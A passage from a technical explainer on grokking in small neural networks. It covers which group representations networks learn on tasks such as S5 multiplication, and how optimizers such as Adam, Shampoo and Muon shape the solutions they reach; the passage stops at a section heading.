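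Without weight decay, none of Xu's networks generalized within their training limits, which ranged from 50,000 to 250,000 steps. An inverse relation between weight decay and the time to generalize would explain this, since the time becomes infinite at zero decay. A finite time longer than these limits would produce the same result.

### Grokking without weight decay

Other networks generalize without weight decay, including the division network of Power and colleagues and the student network of Singh and colleagues. In a simple counterexample, Kumar and colleagues trained a network with 100 hidden neurons on 90% of the addition table modulo 23, using plain gradient descent without weight decay, and it grokked while its weight norm increased. Even *Omnigrok* reports a delayed drop in test loss on a molecular dataset with enlarged initial weights and no weight decay. Liu and colleagues took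 this as a sign of implicit regularization, a preference for certain solutions that comes from the training process itself.

Weight norm is widely observed to correlate with delayed generalization, but *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal relationship between them as unclear.

One reply is that weight decay mainly affects how quickly a network generalizes. In classification, gradient descent tends toward maximum-margin solutions even without weight decay, because larger logits keep lowering the loss after every answer is correct. Lyu and colleagues removed weight decay from their modular addition experiment and found that the network still generalized perfectly in the end. But test accuracy rose over training times from about 10¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which they could reach only by increasing the learning rate as the loss fell. *A Theoretical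 Framework for Grokking* (2025) also describes a fast lazy fit followed by a slow drift toward the rich solution, with a later and less sharp transition when there is no weight decay.

Kumar and colleagues reply that the key is leaving the lazy regime, by whatever means. In their examples, the network first fits the data imperfectly with its initial features, and the remaining error then changes those features. This is compatible with the spectral theory, in which weight decay keeps the error from ever disappearing completely. Without decay, the error can become too small to change the weights noticeably, and a network may get stuck before its features are good enough. That might explain why Xu's networks failed at zero decay and Kumar's did not, but the experiments also differed in architecture, loss function and data fraction, and nobody has yet isolated the cause.

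Miller, O'Neill and Bui found grokking in linear regression and Gaussian processes, which have no neural features to change. This is a more serious difficulty for the lazy-to-rich account. Delayed generalization is therefore not enough to show that a network has moved from lazy to rich training, which requires measuring the features or the kernel.

### Misaligned low-loss regions

Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, regard initialization, learning rate and weight decay as secondary causes of grokking. (This is not the Tian who derived how the data fraction scales with the modulus.) They compare the set of all weight settings with low training loss to the set with low validation loss. If the two sets mostly overlap, a network that fits the training data generalizes immediately. If they overlap only partly, the network can fit the training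 data first and reach the overlap later. The architecture and the data determine the two sets, while initialization, learning rate and weight decay affect the path that training takes through them.

Part of this is true by definition, since a network that has memorized its training data is in the first set and outside the second. The account's predictions about which data should prevent grokking are more informative. Tian and colleagues trained a transformer on half of the addition table modulo 97, but always kept a + b and b + a on the same side of the split. The training set was the same size but contained only about half the table's distinct sums, because most examples came in mirrored pairs. Ten runs with different seeds and splits all failed to generalize, although the optimizer, learning rate and weight decay were the same as in a run that grokked. Grokking gradually returned as they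 relaxed the rule so that only about 70% of mirrored pairs stayed together.

This is good evidence that the choice of examples can matter more than weight decay. It is weaker evidence that the mirrored split contains too little information, because Pracher and colleagues trained on half of the unordered pairs modulo 97, about as many distinct sums as in the mirrored split. Their networks, without attention, still reached 50% accuracy on the withheld pairs after about 20,200 steps on average. Whether a set of examples is sufficient therefore also depends on the architecture or the training procedure.

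Tian and colleagues also swept learning rate and weight decay on a harder task, powers modulo 1,997, while increasing the range of numbers in the data. With small ranges, many settings led to memorization. At the largest range, none did, and some led to immediate generalization. This supports the claim that enough data can rule out memorization at every setting tested. No setting produced grokking at any range, so the sweep does not show that more data eliminates grokking.

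## Which group representations a network learns

Modular addition is one of many tasks in which a network learns to combine the elements of a group. A frequency in modular addition is an example of an irreducible representation, or irrep. The frequencies for a prime modulus are all equally hard to use, but the irreps of other groups differ in size, so experiments on those groups can show which kinds of irrep networks tend to learn.

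### The symmetries of a triangle

A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into an element of the set. The rule must be associative, one element (the identity) must change nothing, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. The symmetries of an equilateral triangle form a group of six elements: turns by 0°, 120° and 240°, and flips over three axes. Doing any two of these in a row has the same effect as doing one of the six. The order matters, unlike in addition, because a turn followed by a flip usually gives a different result from the flip followed by the turn.

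A representation assigns a matrix to each element of a group so that combining elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. An irrep is one that does not split into smaller representations. The triangle group has three irreps. The trivial irrep assigns 1 to every element. The sign irrep assigns 1 to turns and −1 to flips, which works because two flips make a turn. The two-dimensional irrep assigns each movement the 2 × 2 matrix that carries it out in the plane. The matrices of an irrep of dimension d have d² entries, and the values of d² for all the irreps of a finite group add up to the number of elements, here 1 + 1 + 4 = 6.

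The trace of a matrix, which is the sum of its diagonal entries, turns an irrep ρ into a test for the right answer. For inputs a and b and a candidate answer c, the score is

$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big) = \mathrm{tr}\,\rho(abc^{-1})$$

If c is correct, abc⁻¹ is the identity, and no other element has a larger trace. The scores in the triangle group are as follows.

| Candidate answer | Two-dimensional irrep | Sign irrep | Sum |
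|---|---|---|---|
| The correct one | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Two wrong ones of the same type (turn or flip) | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Three wrong ones of the other type | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The two-dimensional irrep is enough to find the answer, while the sign irrep alone leaves three candidates tied. Using both widens the gap between the right answer and the next best from 2 to 3. In modular addition, each frequency corresponds to a set of 2 × 2 rotation matrices, and the trace of the matrix for a + b − c is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), which is twice the clock's logit.

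### Different irreps in different runs

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* that networks compute this trace for any finite group. In their account, the embeddings store the matrices for a and b, the ReLU layer multiplies them, and the output layer multiplies the result by the matrix for c⁻¹ and takes the trace.

The main example was S₅, the group of all 120 permutations of five objects. Its irreps have dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. The sign irrep separates permutations made with an even number of swaps from those made with an odd number. The standard irrep, which has dimension 4, comes from taking the matrices that permute five coordinates and removing the coordinates' average. Multiplying it by the sign irrep gives the other four-dimensional irrep, sign-standard.

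The most closely examined network used the sign and standard irreps. Nearly all the variance in its embeddings lay in the 17 of 120 dimensions that belong to these two irreps. The traces for the two irreps explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and discarding the rest of the logits did not hurt performance.

The evidence for matrix multiplication was less direct. Only 11.3% of the variance in the neurons of the standard irrep corresponded to the matrix for the product ab, and most of the remainder depended on a or b alone. The ab component was still essential, because removing it raised the loss from 0.000002 to 7.55. But Chughtai and colleagues did not work out how ReLU neurons would multiply 4 × 4 matrices.

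Chughtai and colleagues found the same pattern in simple networks and transformers trained on seven groups, but the irreducible representations (irreps) that the networks learned differed from run to run, as did their number and the order in which they appeared. On S₅, networks learned the sign and standard irreps most often, sign-standard and the two five-dimensional irreps less often, and the six-dimensional one never. They concluded that networks learn circuits from a shared family but do not all learn the same ones, which they call weak universality.

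### Permutations sorted into cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same architecture but came to a different conclusion. They trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆, the permutations of six objects, and found neurons that sort permutations into cosets. A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group, and combining each of its elements with one fixed element of the group gives a coset. For example, the 24 permutations in S₅ that move object 5 to position 1 form a coset. S₅ has 156 subgroups and therefore many exact cosets, whereas addition modulo a prime has only approximate ones.

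Suppose a neuron has to detect whether ab, which applies b first, moves object 5 to position 1. This happens when b moves object 5 to some position and a moves the contents of that position to position 1. The neuron can assign the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five positions. It takes the value of the position where b puts object 5 and subtracts the value of the position whose contents a moves to position 1. The result is 0 exactly when the two positions are the same.

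An active neuron is therefore evidence that the product does not move object 5 to position 1. Because ReLU also sets negative results to 0, the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed. There are 25 combinations of object and position, and together they identify the permutation.

Stander and colleagues tested this account by altering trained networks. In 126 of the 128 S₅ networks, removing every neuron whose values did not concentrate on cosets left the accuracy unchanged. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. Their account predicts such an improvement because it relies only on whether a value is zero or nonzero. They found neither stored matrices nor matrix multiplication for any irrep except the sign irrep, whose matrices are just 1 and −1.

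The logits could not settle the disagreement. For the standard irrep, the trace of a permutation's matrix is the number of objects it leaves in place, minus 1. The trace for abc⁻¹ is therefore the number of objects that ab and c move to the same position, minus 1. A network that counts the cosets shared by ab and c gets the same result, up to a constant, without multiplying any matrices. Stander and colleagues use a more general form of this argument to explain why the logits correlate with traces.

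### One structure behind both accounts

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found a structure that accounts for both sets of observations. It relies on a set of vectors that the matrices of an irrep permute. In the triangle group, the three corners are such a set, because every turn or flip moves corners to corners. For the standard irrep of S₅, the set is five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space.

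Each neuron in their circuit uses a pair of vectors, u and v, from the set. All neurons in the circuit share another vector, r. After a change of variables, the logit is

$$Q_{abc} = -\sum_{u,v} u^{\top}\rho(a^{-1}cb^{-1})\,v\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big[r\cdot(u-v)\big]$$

When c = ab, the matrix in the middle is the identity, so each term contains the inner product of u and v. This product is largest when u = v, but the ReLU factor is then 0. In the triangle group, u and v are corners at distance 1 from the center, and two different corners have an inner product of −½. Every remaining term therefore raises the logit of the right answer or leaves it unchanged. For a wrong answer, the matrix can move v onto a different corner u. The inner product is then 1, and the term lowers the wrong answer's logit if its ReLU factor is positive.

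The weights of such a neuron come from a single irrep, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed. They are also constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had observed, because all elements that leave v in place give the same value. Wu and colleagues prove that any weights with both properties come from a set of this kind. The two earlier papers each described one property of the same neurons, but neither established how the neurons work together.

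Wu and colleagues checked the explanation by turning it into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. If the explanation describes the network well, the guarantee should be close to the true accuracy. For 45 of 100 networks trained on S₅, the program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy, in about a third of the time needed to test every input. For roughly half, it guaranteed nothing, and in many of these networks the vector r varied between neurons or some pairs of u and v were missing.

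A similar program based on cosets alone gave no guarantee for any network. Wu and colleagues caution that this may be partly due to how they translated the coset account into a program. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account could not describe, and the results were in the same direction. The interventions are therefore only weak evidence for that account.

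Every network that Wu and colleagues examined had neurons with both properties, so the remaining uncertainty is mainly about how the neurons combine in the half of the networks that the program could not verify. This matters little for studying selection, because if each neuron belongs to one irrep, researchers can determine which irreps a network uses without deciding whether it multiplies matrices or counts cosets.

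### Circuit size and margin

The structure may also explain why networks learn the standard irrep more often than sign-standard, although both have dimension 4. This preference had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues, since sign-standard performs better for a given weight norm. The smallest suitable set of vectors has five members for the standard irrep and ten for sign-standard. A complete circuit needs one neuron for each pair of vectors, so it takes 25 neurons for the standard irrep and 100 for sign-standard. The main S₅ network has 128 hidden neurons, so a complete sign-standard circuit would leave only 28 for anything else.

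Wu and colleagues report that ranking the irreps of S₅ by the size of these sets gives the same order as ranking them by how often networks learned them, while ranking by dimension does not. However, the frequencies were already known when they proposed this explanation. Varying the network's width would be a stronger test, because a smaller circuit should have less of an advantage when neurons are plentiful.

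*Feature Emergence via Margin Maximization* (Morwani et al., 2023) studies networks with one hidden layer and a squaring activation. It shows that, for a given weight size, the solution with the largest margin between right and wrong answers has the irrep structure that Chughtai and colleagues observed. That solution's logits are a sum of traces with positive weights.

In modular addition, the largest-margin solution includes every frequency. For the symmetry group of a triangle, multiplying each irrep's trace by the irrep's dimension and summing over all the irreps gives the right answer a score of 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 and every wrong answer a score of 0.

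Networks trained on S₅ usually kept only two irreps, so margin maximization is a better explanation of why networks use irreps than of which ones they leave out. These networks had ReLU neurons, which the result for squaring activations does not cover. They also had trainable embeddings, which reduce the number of frequencies in modular addition.

### Small irreps first

A network can also learn some irreps earlier than others. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, derived this order for networks that combine a sequence of k group elements. The networks start with extremely small weights, so their output is almost zero at first. Each neuron slowly turns toward the irrep that would most reduce the remaining error. Once aligned, neurons grow quickly and the loss drops. The other neurons then turn toward the next irrep. The loss curve looks like a staircase,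 with one step for each irrep (or pair of complex-conjugate irreps).

At each stage, the network learns the remaining irrep with the highest score

$$\frac{\lVert\hat{x}[\rho]\rVert^{\,k+1}}{(C_\rho\, n_\rho)^{(k-1)/2}}$$

Here n is the irrep's dimension, and C is 1 for a real irrep and 2 for a complex one. The numerator depends on how strongly the irrep is present in the numbers that encode each group element. With one-hot inputs, this strength is 1 for every irrep, so only the dimension matters in the triangle group.

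| Elements in the sequence | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the sign irrep | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Score of the two-dimensional irrep | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The theory therefore predicts that networks learn the sign irrep first and that its lead grows with sequence length. Marchetti and colleagues trained networks on the triangle group with sequences of two to five elements, and the time between learning the sign irrep and the two-dimensional one increased with length. However, they also increased the scale of the initial weights with each added element, from 0.0000002 for two elements to 0.002 for five, so the runs agree with the prediction but do not isolate the effect of length.

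The small gap in scores at two elements may explain why Chughtai and colleagues, who used only pairs, saw no strict order by dimension. According to the formula, the order would reverse at two elements, with the two-dimensional irrep coming first, if the encoding represented that irrep more than 12% more strongly than the sign irrep. At five elements, the difference would have to exceed 26%.

The formula predicts the order in which a network learns irreps but not the final set, because a sufficiently wide network eventually learns every irrep present in the encoding. For the triangle group, the exact solution that Marchetti and colleagues construct needs 108 neurons for sequences of two elements and 12,480 for sequences of five, nearly all of them for the two-dimensional irrep. Fewer neurons might be enough, but the number needed still grows exponentially with sequence length in networks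 with one hidden layer. Deeper or recurrent networks can avoid this growth by combining elements step by step, though Marchetti and colleagues do not prove that training finds such solutions.

The derivation assumes a polynomial activation, squared error, training on every possible sequence and initial weights close to zero. It also assumes that each neuron keeps the same irrep while the loss drops, which was approximately true in experiments with small initial weights. ReLU networks learned irreps in a similar order. Networks with some other activations learned several irreps at about the same time.

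### A proof for every finite group

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) proves a related result without assuming that neurons stay aligned. For any finite group, each neuron almost surely ends up with a single nontrivial irrep, together with its complex conjugate if it has one. The neuron's coefficients for that irrep form a rank-one matrix, so they don't keep the irrep's full matrix structure. Of the matrices for the two inputs and the output, one is proportional to the product of the other two.

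The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer, a squaring activation and one-hot inputs, trained on every pair of elements. The first stage of training changes only the directions of the weights, while a small fixed factor keeps the logits close to zero. The second stage changes only the scale. The proof also replaces the loss with an approximation that is accurate for small logits.

Even if each neuron converges to a single irrep, the network can give wrong answers, because the neurons together might not cover enough irreps. The paper proves perfect accuracy only for commutative groups in which no irrep except the trivial one is its own conjugate. In an experiment, the network also reached perfect accuracy on a noncommutative group of 21 elements. Training uses the whole table, so the theorem does not cover generalization to withheld pairs.

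The proof does not determine which irrep a neuron selects in a general group. In experiments on S₄, the permutations of four objects, more neurons selected larger irreps, even though smaller irreps can reach higher values of the quantity that training increases. The paper attributes this to the starting weights. Random weights are spread evenly over all matrix entries, and larger irreps have more entries. In the triangle group, for example, the two-dimensional irrep has four of the five nontrivial entries, so it starts with a larger share of the weights than the sign irrep.

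A network can learn an irrep first and still use few neurons for it. In the main S₅ network of Chughtai and colleagues, the sign irrep appeared around epoch 250 and the standard irrep around epoch 50,000, but only 7 neurons used the sign irrep, while 119 used the standard one. The network's activation and training procedure differed from those in either theory, so this example illustrates how the two results can be compatible but does not test them.

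### Computing the target before training

*Grokking as a Subspace Search* (Jeong, Kim and Hwang, 2026) makes the most direct attempt to predict from the task alone what a network will learn. A one-hot input for a group of |G| elements has |G| dimensions, and each irrep of dimension d occupies d² of them. Formulas from group theory identify these dimensions using only the group's multiplication table, which lists the product of every pair of elements.

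Jeong and colleagues define a target subspace as one made of complete irreps that are faithful, meaning that together they distinguish every element from the identity. The irreps must be complete because a network with only part of one loses some of the products it needs for the trace. In the triangle group, the sign irrep is not faithful because it gives every turn the same value as the identity. The two-dimensional irrep is faithful, so the smallest target subspace has four of the six dimensions. On S₅, the two four-dimensional irreps tie for the smallest target, with 16 of the 120 dimensions each.

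Jeong and colleagues tested this with networks trained on 40% of the S₅ table. Ordinary networks fitted the training data by step 400 but reached 95% test accuracy only after a median of 64,050 steps. When the embeddings and output weights were restricted to the target subspace, the median fell to 150 steps. A random 16-dimensional subspace gave only 0.8% test accuracy, and half of the target subspace gave 23.4%, so reducing the dimension does not explain the speedup.

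The restriction gives the network much of the solution, so it is more informative that ordinary networks approach the same subspace. The target subspace contained about 13% of the squared size of their embeddings at the start of training and a median of 90.5% at the end. Jeong and colleagues also paused 20 runs at step 5,000 and rotated the embeddings toward the target. This shortened the time to generalization by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.1 for an equally large rotation toward a random subspace. Moving closer to the target is therefore a cause of generalization.

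During most of the delay, the networks relied on the sign irrep. At step 10,000, it accounted for 96% of the part of the logits that irreps could explain. This agrees with the theory that networks learn small irreps first, although the S₅ networks did not meet its assumptions.

The theory also predicts a limit on a network's accuracy when its inputs are restricted to irreps that are not faithful. Such a network cannot tell certain elements apart, so on the multiplication task its accuracy over all pairs is at most 1/K, where K is the number of elements that the irreps treat like the identity. With only the sign irrep, the limit is 1/3 for the triangle group and 1/60 for S₅. Across 157 restricted setups of this kind, on multiplication and three related tasks, final accuracies were on average within 3% of the computed limits. This confirms that networks reach the limits but, as Jeong and colleagues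 acknowledge, does not test whether the grokking delay is a search for the target subspace.

The multiplication table does not fully determine which irrep a network learns. On S₅, it leaves a tie between the standard and sign-standard irreps, but the networks in all 20 ordinary runs learned the same one, the irrep of the coset circuit known from earlier work. Jeong and colleagues do not know why, though the difference between 25 and 100 neurons is a plausible reason that they did not test. The preference was easy to overcome. When they rotated the initial embeddings so that 18% of their squared size belonged to the other irrep, the networks learned that irrep in all five runs.

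The smallest target also does not describe everything a network learns. In eight of the 20 runs, it contained only 33% to 57% of the final embeddings, yet these networks generalized fully. Chughtai and colleagues had also found that some networks trained on S₅ used five-dimensional irreps, which the rule of smallest total dimension would exclude.

The time to generalization also requires measurements from training. Jeong and colleagues related it to the initial share α₀ of the embeddings in the target subspace by

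$$\tau = t_0 + C\,\alpha_0^{-p}$$

With its three constants fitted to runs that started closer to the target than chance, the formula predicted 63,158 steps for ordinary training, within 1.4% of the observed median. But the fitted exponent p ranged from 3.16 to 4.18 across fits and data splits, and the formula has no established derivation from the optimizer. The method also needs inputs on which the group acts visibly, such as one-hot inputs, and is undefined for tasks without algebraic structure.

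The prediction is much less specific for modular addition, where the multiplication table identifies the kind of feature the network needs but not which frequencies it will learn. When the modulus is prime, every nonzero frequency corresponds to a faithful two-dimensional representation. For p = 113, there are 56 such frequencies, and trained transformers typically combine several of them.

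## Optimizers and learning-rate schedules

The optimizer affects how many frequencies a network uses for modular addition. When many solutions fit the training data, each optimizer tends to reach a particular kind of solution, and researchers call this tendency its implicit bias.

### Three updates from one gradient

Most of a network's weights form matrices, so the gradient G for a layer is a matrix too. Gradient descent subtracts a multiple of it, where η is the learning rate:

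$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\, G$$

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same with the gradient from a random batch of examples. Adam keeps a running average M of the gradient and another, S, of its squared entries, and divides entry by entry:

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\,\frac{M}{\sqrt{S}+\varepsilon}$$

The constant ε prevents division by zero. If Adam used only the current gradient, the division would leave only the sign of each gradient entry, and every weight would move by the same amount. AdamW is Adam with weight decay applied as a separate step.

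Muon, an optimizer from 2024, works on the matrix as a whole. Every matrix factors as G = UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain perpendicular directions and Σ contains the singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along each direction. Muon sets all the nonzero singular values to 1, a step known as orthogonalization:

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\, UV^{\top}$$

In practice, Muon also averages gradients over time and only approximates UVᵀ, usually with five rounds of a polynomial formula called Newton–Schulz iterations.

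For the same gradient, and without any averaging, the three rules give different directions:

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}\qquad \text{Adam: }\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad \text{Muon: }\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The gradient has singular values 3 and 1, so gradient descent changes the layer three times as much along one direction as along the other. Adam's update has singular values 2 and 0, so here it changes the layer along only one direction, while Muon changes it equally along both.

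*Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification* (Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis, 2025) describes gradient descent, Adam without averaging, and Muon as versions of steepest descent. Each picks the direction that lowers the loss fastest for a step of a given size, but they measure size differently. Gradient descent uses the square root of the sum of the squares of the step's entries, Adam without averaging uses the largest absolute entry, and Muon uses the largest singular value.

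### Two solutions to one equation

*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the consequences with a two-weight model and a single training example, which has input (1, 2) and target 1. The model's output on this input is w₁ + 2w₂, so every point on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 fits the example perfectly.

Suppose both weights start at zero. The gradient is always a multiple of the input (1, 2), so gradient descent moves along that direction and ends at (0.2, 0.4). A rule that uses only the gradient's signs moves both weights equally and ends at (1/3, 1/3), provided that its steps shrink as it approaches the line of solutions. Adam with ε = 0 follows the same path as the sign rule, because M and √S are both twice as large for the second weight, so their ratio is the same for both weights. On a new input (2, 1), the gradient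 descent solution gives 0.8 and the sign rule solution gives 1.0. Gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, and the sign rule finds the one whose largest weight is smallest.

For linear models with squared error, Gunasekar and colleagues show that gradient descent reaches the solution nearest its starting point, whatever the learning rate or batch size. They found no equally simple rule for steepest descent in general. In classification, however, steepest descent does follow a simple rule. The weights keep growing, and their direction approaches the maximum-margin solution, with weight size measured by the norm that defines the optimizer's steps. Fan and colleagues extended this result to multiclass classification, and to Adam and an idealized Muon.

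These results describe the limit of endless training, where small details can matter. In *From Spectral to Frobenius*, Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) proved that practical Muon eventually has the same preference as gradient descent in linear classification. Practical Muon divides the gradient by its size plus a small constant. Once the gradient is much smaller than the constant, the update becomes almost proportional to the gradient. In their simplest example, two weights should end in the ratio 2 under gradient descent and 1 under exact Muon. Under practical Muon, the ratio approached 2 over 500,000 steps, and did so sooner with a larger constant.

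Fan and colleagues saw a similar switch in Adam, but with the usual value of ε, it occurred only after unrealistically long training. Knowing which optimizer was used is therefore not enough to predict the solution, even in a linear model.

### The case that optimizers change the kind of solution

Differences of this kind have been known since at least 2017, when *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues) presented a classification problem that gradient descent solves without test errors, while Adam gets almost half the answers wrong. The paper also reported that Adam and similar methods generalized worse on several deep networks. But in the simulations of *On Generalization of Adaptive Methods for Over-parameterized Linear Regression* (2020), adaptive methods did not find the smallest-norm solution and often predicted better as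 a result.

In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers judge optimizers too much by speed. In their view, an architecture determines which functions a network can represent, while the optimizer helps determine which of them training can reach. They suggest choosing optimizers for the properties of the solutions they produce, even if training is somewhat slower.

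In their main example, Pascanu and colleagues compare SGD and AdamW with Shampoo, an optimizer that accounts for how changing one weight affects the gradients of others. They expected Shampoo to make fewer unnecessary changes, so that the network would store each task in fewer dimensions. A small network learned three versions of a handwritten-digit task in sequence, each with the pixels in a different order. They tuned each optimizer separately and ran ten seeds, using the same initial weights across optimizers for each seed. Shampoo gave the best final average accuracy across the three tasks because the network forgot less, and the network's features did occupy fewer dimensions. In another test, a network learned the digits two at a time. With Adam, it ended up accurate only on the last pair, even with a lower learning rate, whereas with Shampoo it retained some of what it had learned about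 the earlier pairs.

The optimizer can also encourage sparsity, meaning that most weights are close to zero. If it multiplies each weight's gradient by $|\theta|^{\beta}$, where θ is the weight and β is positive, small weights hardly move. With β = 1, a weight of 0.01 moves a hundredth as far as a weight of 1 with the same gradient. Training then relies on the weights that are already large, and the rest can be removed with little loss.

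Pascanu and colleagues compare these examples to thought experiments, and the evidence is limited. Networks trained with Shampoo forgot less and used fewer dimensions, but nobody varied the number of dimensions separately to test whether it caused the difference in forgetting. In the sparsity example, the same preference can also be built into the architecture by expressing the weights differently and keeping the optimizer the same.

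Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, give a cleaner demonstration in a nonlinear network. One class of points forms a single cluster on the left, and the other forms two clusters on the right, one high and one low, so the best boundary between the classes is bent. Gradient descent turned all the neurons toward the horizontal direction and produced a straight boundary, while Adam also used the vertical direction and produced a bent one. They proved this difference for gradient descent with infinitesimal steps and Adam without averaging. The vertical part of the gradient is smaller than the horizontal part, but Adam without averaging uses only the sign of each, so it gives them equal weight.

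### Smaller differences after tuning

Much of the reported difference in speed between optimizers comes from unequal tuning. Earlier papers claimed that new optimizers were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives on language models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. In one widely copied setup, tuning the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best alternatives were about 1.4 times as fast for the smallest models and 1.1 times as fast for the largest.

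This weakens the case for switching optimizers to save time, but it is not strong evidence against Pascanu and colleagues, because Wen and colleagues measured loss and benchmark scores, not which algorithms the models had learned.

*The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023) poses a more direct challenge by comparing networks' predictions. Networks with different architectures, sizes, optimizers and initial weights all moved through the same small region of the space of possible predictions. If this holds generally, optimizers have less influence on the learned function than the small examples suggest. However, the paper compared predictions on a fixed dataset, and the strongest evidence for an optimizer effect comes from inputs unlike the training data.

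### Learning features in turn or together

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, trace one such effect to the order in which a network learns features. In a two-layer linear network with small initial weights, gradient descent learns one component of the task at a time, strongest first, and a component of strength s takes a time proportional to 1/s. With exactly orthogonalized updates, all components grow at the same rate, and each takes a time proportional to √s. For components of strength 4 and 1, gradient descent learns the stronger one in a quarter of the time the weaker one takes, whereas orthogonalized updates learn the weaker one in half the time the stronger one takes. The theory that networks learn small irreps first also depends on gradient descent from small weights, so the order it predicts may not hold for Muon.

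Learning components one after another can help a network find structure that several tasks share. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a linear network with seven input sources and seven outputs, all connected through one shared layer. Every pairing of a source with an output required the same mapping, but training covered only 14 of the 49 pairings. SGD and a simplified version of Muon, which orthogonalizes its updates, both fitted these 14 perfectly. The SGD network also handled the other 35, and its shared layer used only about four dimensions, the number the mapping needs. The Muon network used many more dimensions and failed on most of the unseen pairings.

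A small transformer gave a similar result with the full version of Muon. It learned to continue sequences that count around a circle of eight numbers in fixed steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3, and was then tested on steps of −2. With SGD, the network predicted the −2 sequences nearly as well as those with a step of 2, but with Muon it did poorly on −2 despite learning all the training sequences. This is good evidence that the optimizer selected between algorithms, because the architecture and data were the same and the difference appeared only on new inputs.

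Neither order of learning is always better. In another experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues trained networks on images that each contained a handwritten digit and a single bright pixel whose position also indicated the correct label. When the two clues disagreed, the SGD network mostly classified images by the digit, and the Muon network mostly used the pixel. With a brighter pixel, the advantage reversed and Muon did better on images without the pixel. SGD concentrates on the stronger clue, which helps only if that clue is reliable. This may also explain why Vasudeva and colleagues found Adam more robust than SGD on six datasets with misleading clues.

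The results for Shampoo and Muon are harder to reconcile. Both optimizers are related to steepest descent with the size of an update measured by its largest singular value. Yet Shampoo reduced the number of dimensions in one study, while orthogonalized updates, which Muon uses, increased it in the other. The studies used different tasks and update details, so neither result yet supports a general rule about this family of optimizers.

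### Muon on modular addition

Muon usually speeds up grokking on modular addition. *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking* (Wang, 2026) investigates why by separating Muon's two main parts, orthogonalization and a scaling factor that depends on the shape of each matrix. Wang trained a one-layer transformer on 40% of all addition problems modulo 97. The table shows averages over five seeds, with the last two columns measured when the network generalized.

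| Update for the hidden matrices | Steps to 95% accuracy | Largest singular value | Frequencies in the embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Muon | 1,856 | 5.5 | Spread out |
| Orthogonalization only | 1,744 | 6.2 | Spread out |
| Scaling only | 3,088 | 11.0 | Concentrated |
| AdamW | 2,372 | 15.9 | Concentrated |

Orthogonalization alone was as fast as full Muon, and scaling alone was no faster than AdamW, so orthogonalization accounts for the speedup. It also accounts for the different solution, whose largest singular value is about a third of AdamW's and whose embedding uses many frequencies about equally. AdamW trained the embeddings in all four cases, so the hidden layers must have changed the embeddings indirectly, through the gradients that reached them.

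An embedding that had barely moved from its random starting values would also have spread-out frequencies. Wang tested for this by measuring how far each embedding moved relative to its initial size. The result was between 0.994 and 0.998 for every optimizer, which Wang takes as proof that Muon's embeddings are not just leftovers from initialization. The test does not prove this, because an embedding that shrinks to almost nothing also moves by about 1.0 times its initial size, and what remains could still have its initial random pattern. Comparing the directions of the initial and final embeddings would show whether it does.

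The experiment also covers only one small architecture, and its frequency measure averages over the whole embedding, so it can't show whether individual neurons each use a single frequency. The speedup depends on the task and the learning rate. For subtraction, full Muon took 8,925 steps and orthogonalization alone took 6,230, compared with 5,850 for AdamW. At three times the main learning rate, Muon and AdamW reached 95% accuracy on addition about equally fast.

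Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi (2026), in *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers*, confirm the difference in frequencies with a finer measure. Working modulo 113, they counted the waves over both input numbers at once in the network's final features. The Muon networks used the equivalent of 326 waves and the AdamW networks 5. Waves that depend only on the sum of the two numbers carried 28% of the power with Muon and 91% with AdamW. Removing both Muon's orthogonalization and the normalization that precedes it reduced the count to 4.

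Calling this a new algorithm would be premature. A common test keeps only the waves in the network's output that depend on the sum, then checks whether the answers are still correct. Janati and colleagues show that this filter averages the output over all pairs with the same sum, so even a lookup table of the training examples can pass with 100% accuracy. The test therefore cannot show whether the Muon and AdamW networks add in the same way.

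### Collapse after grokking

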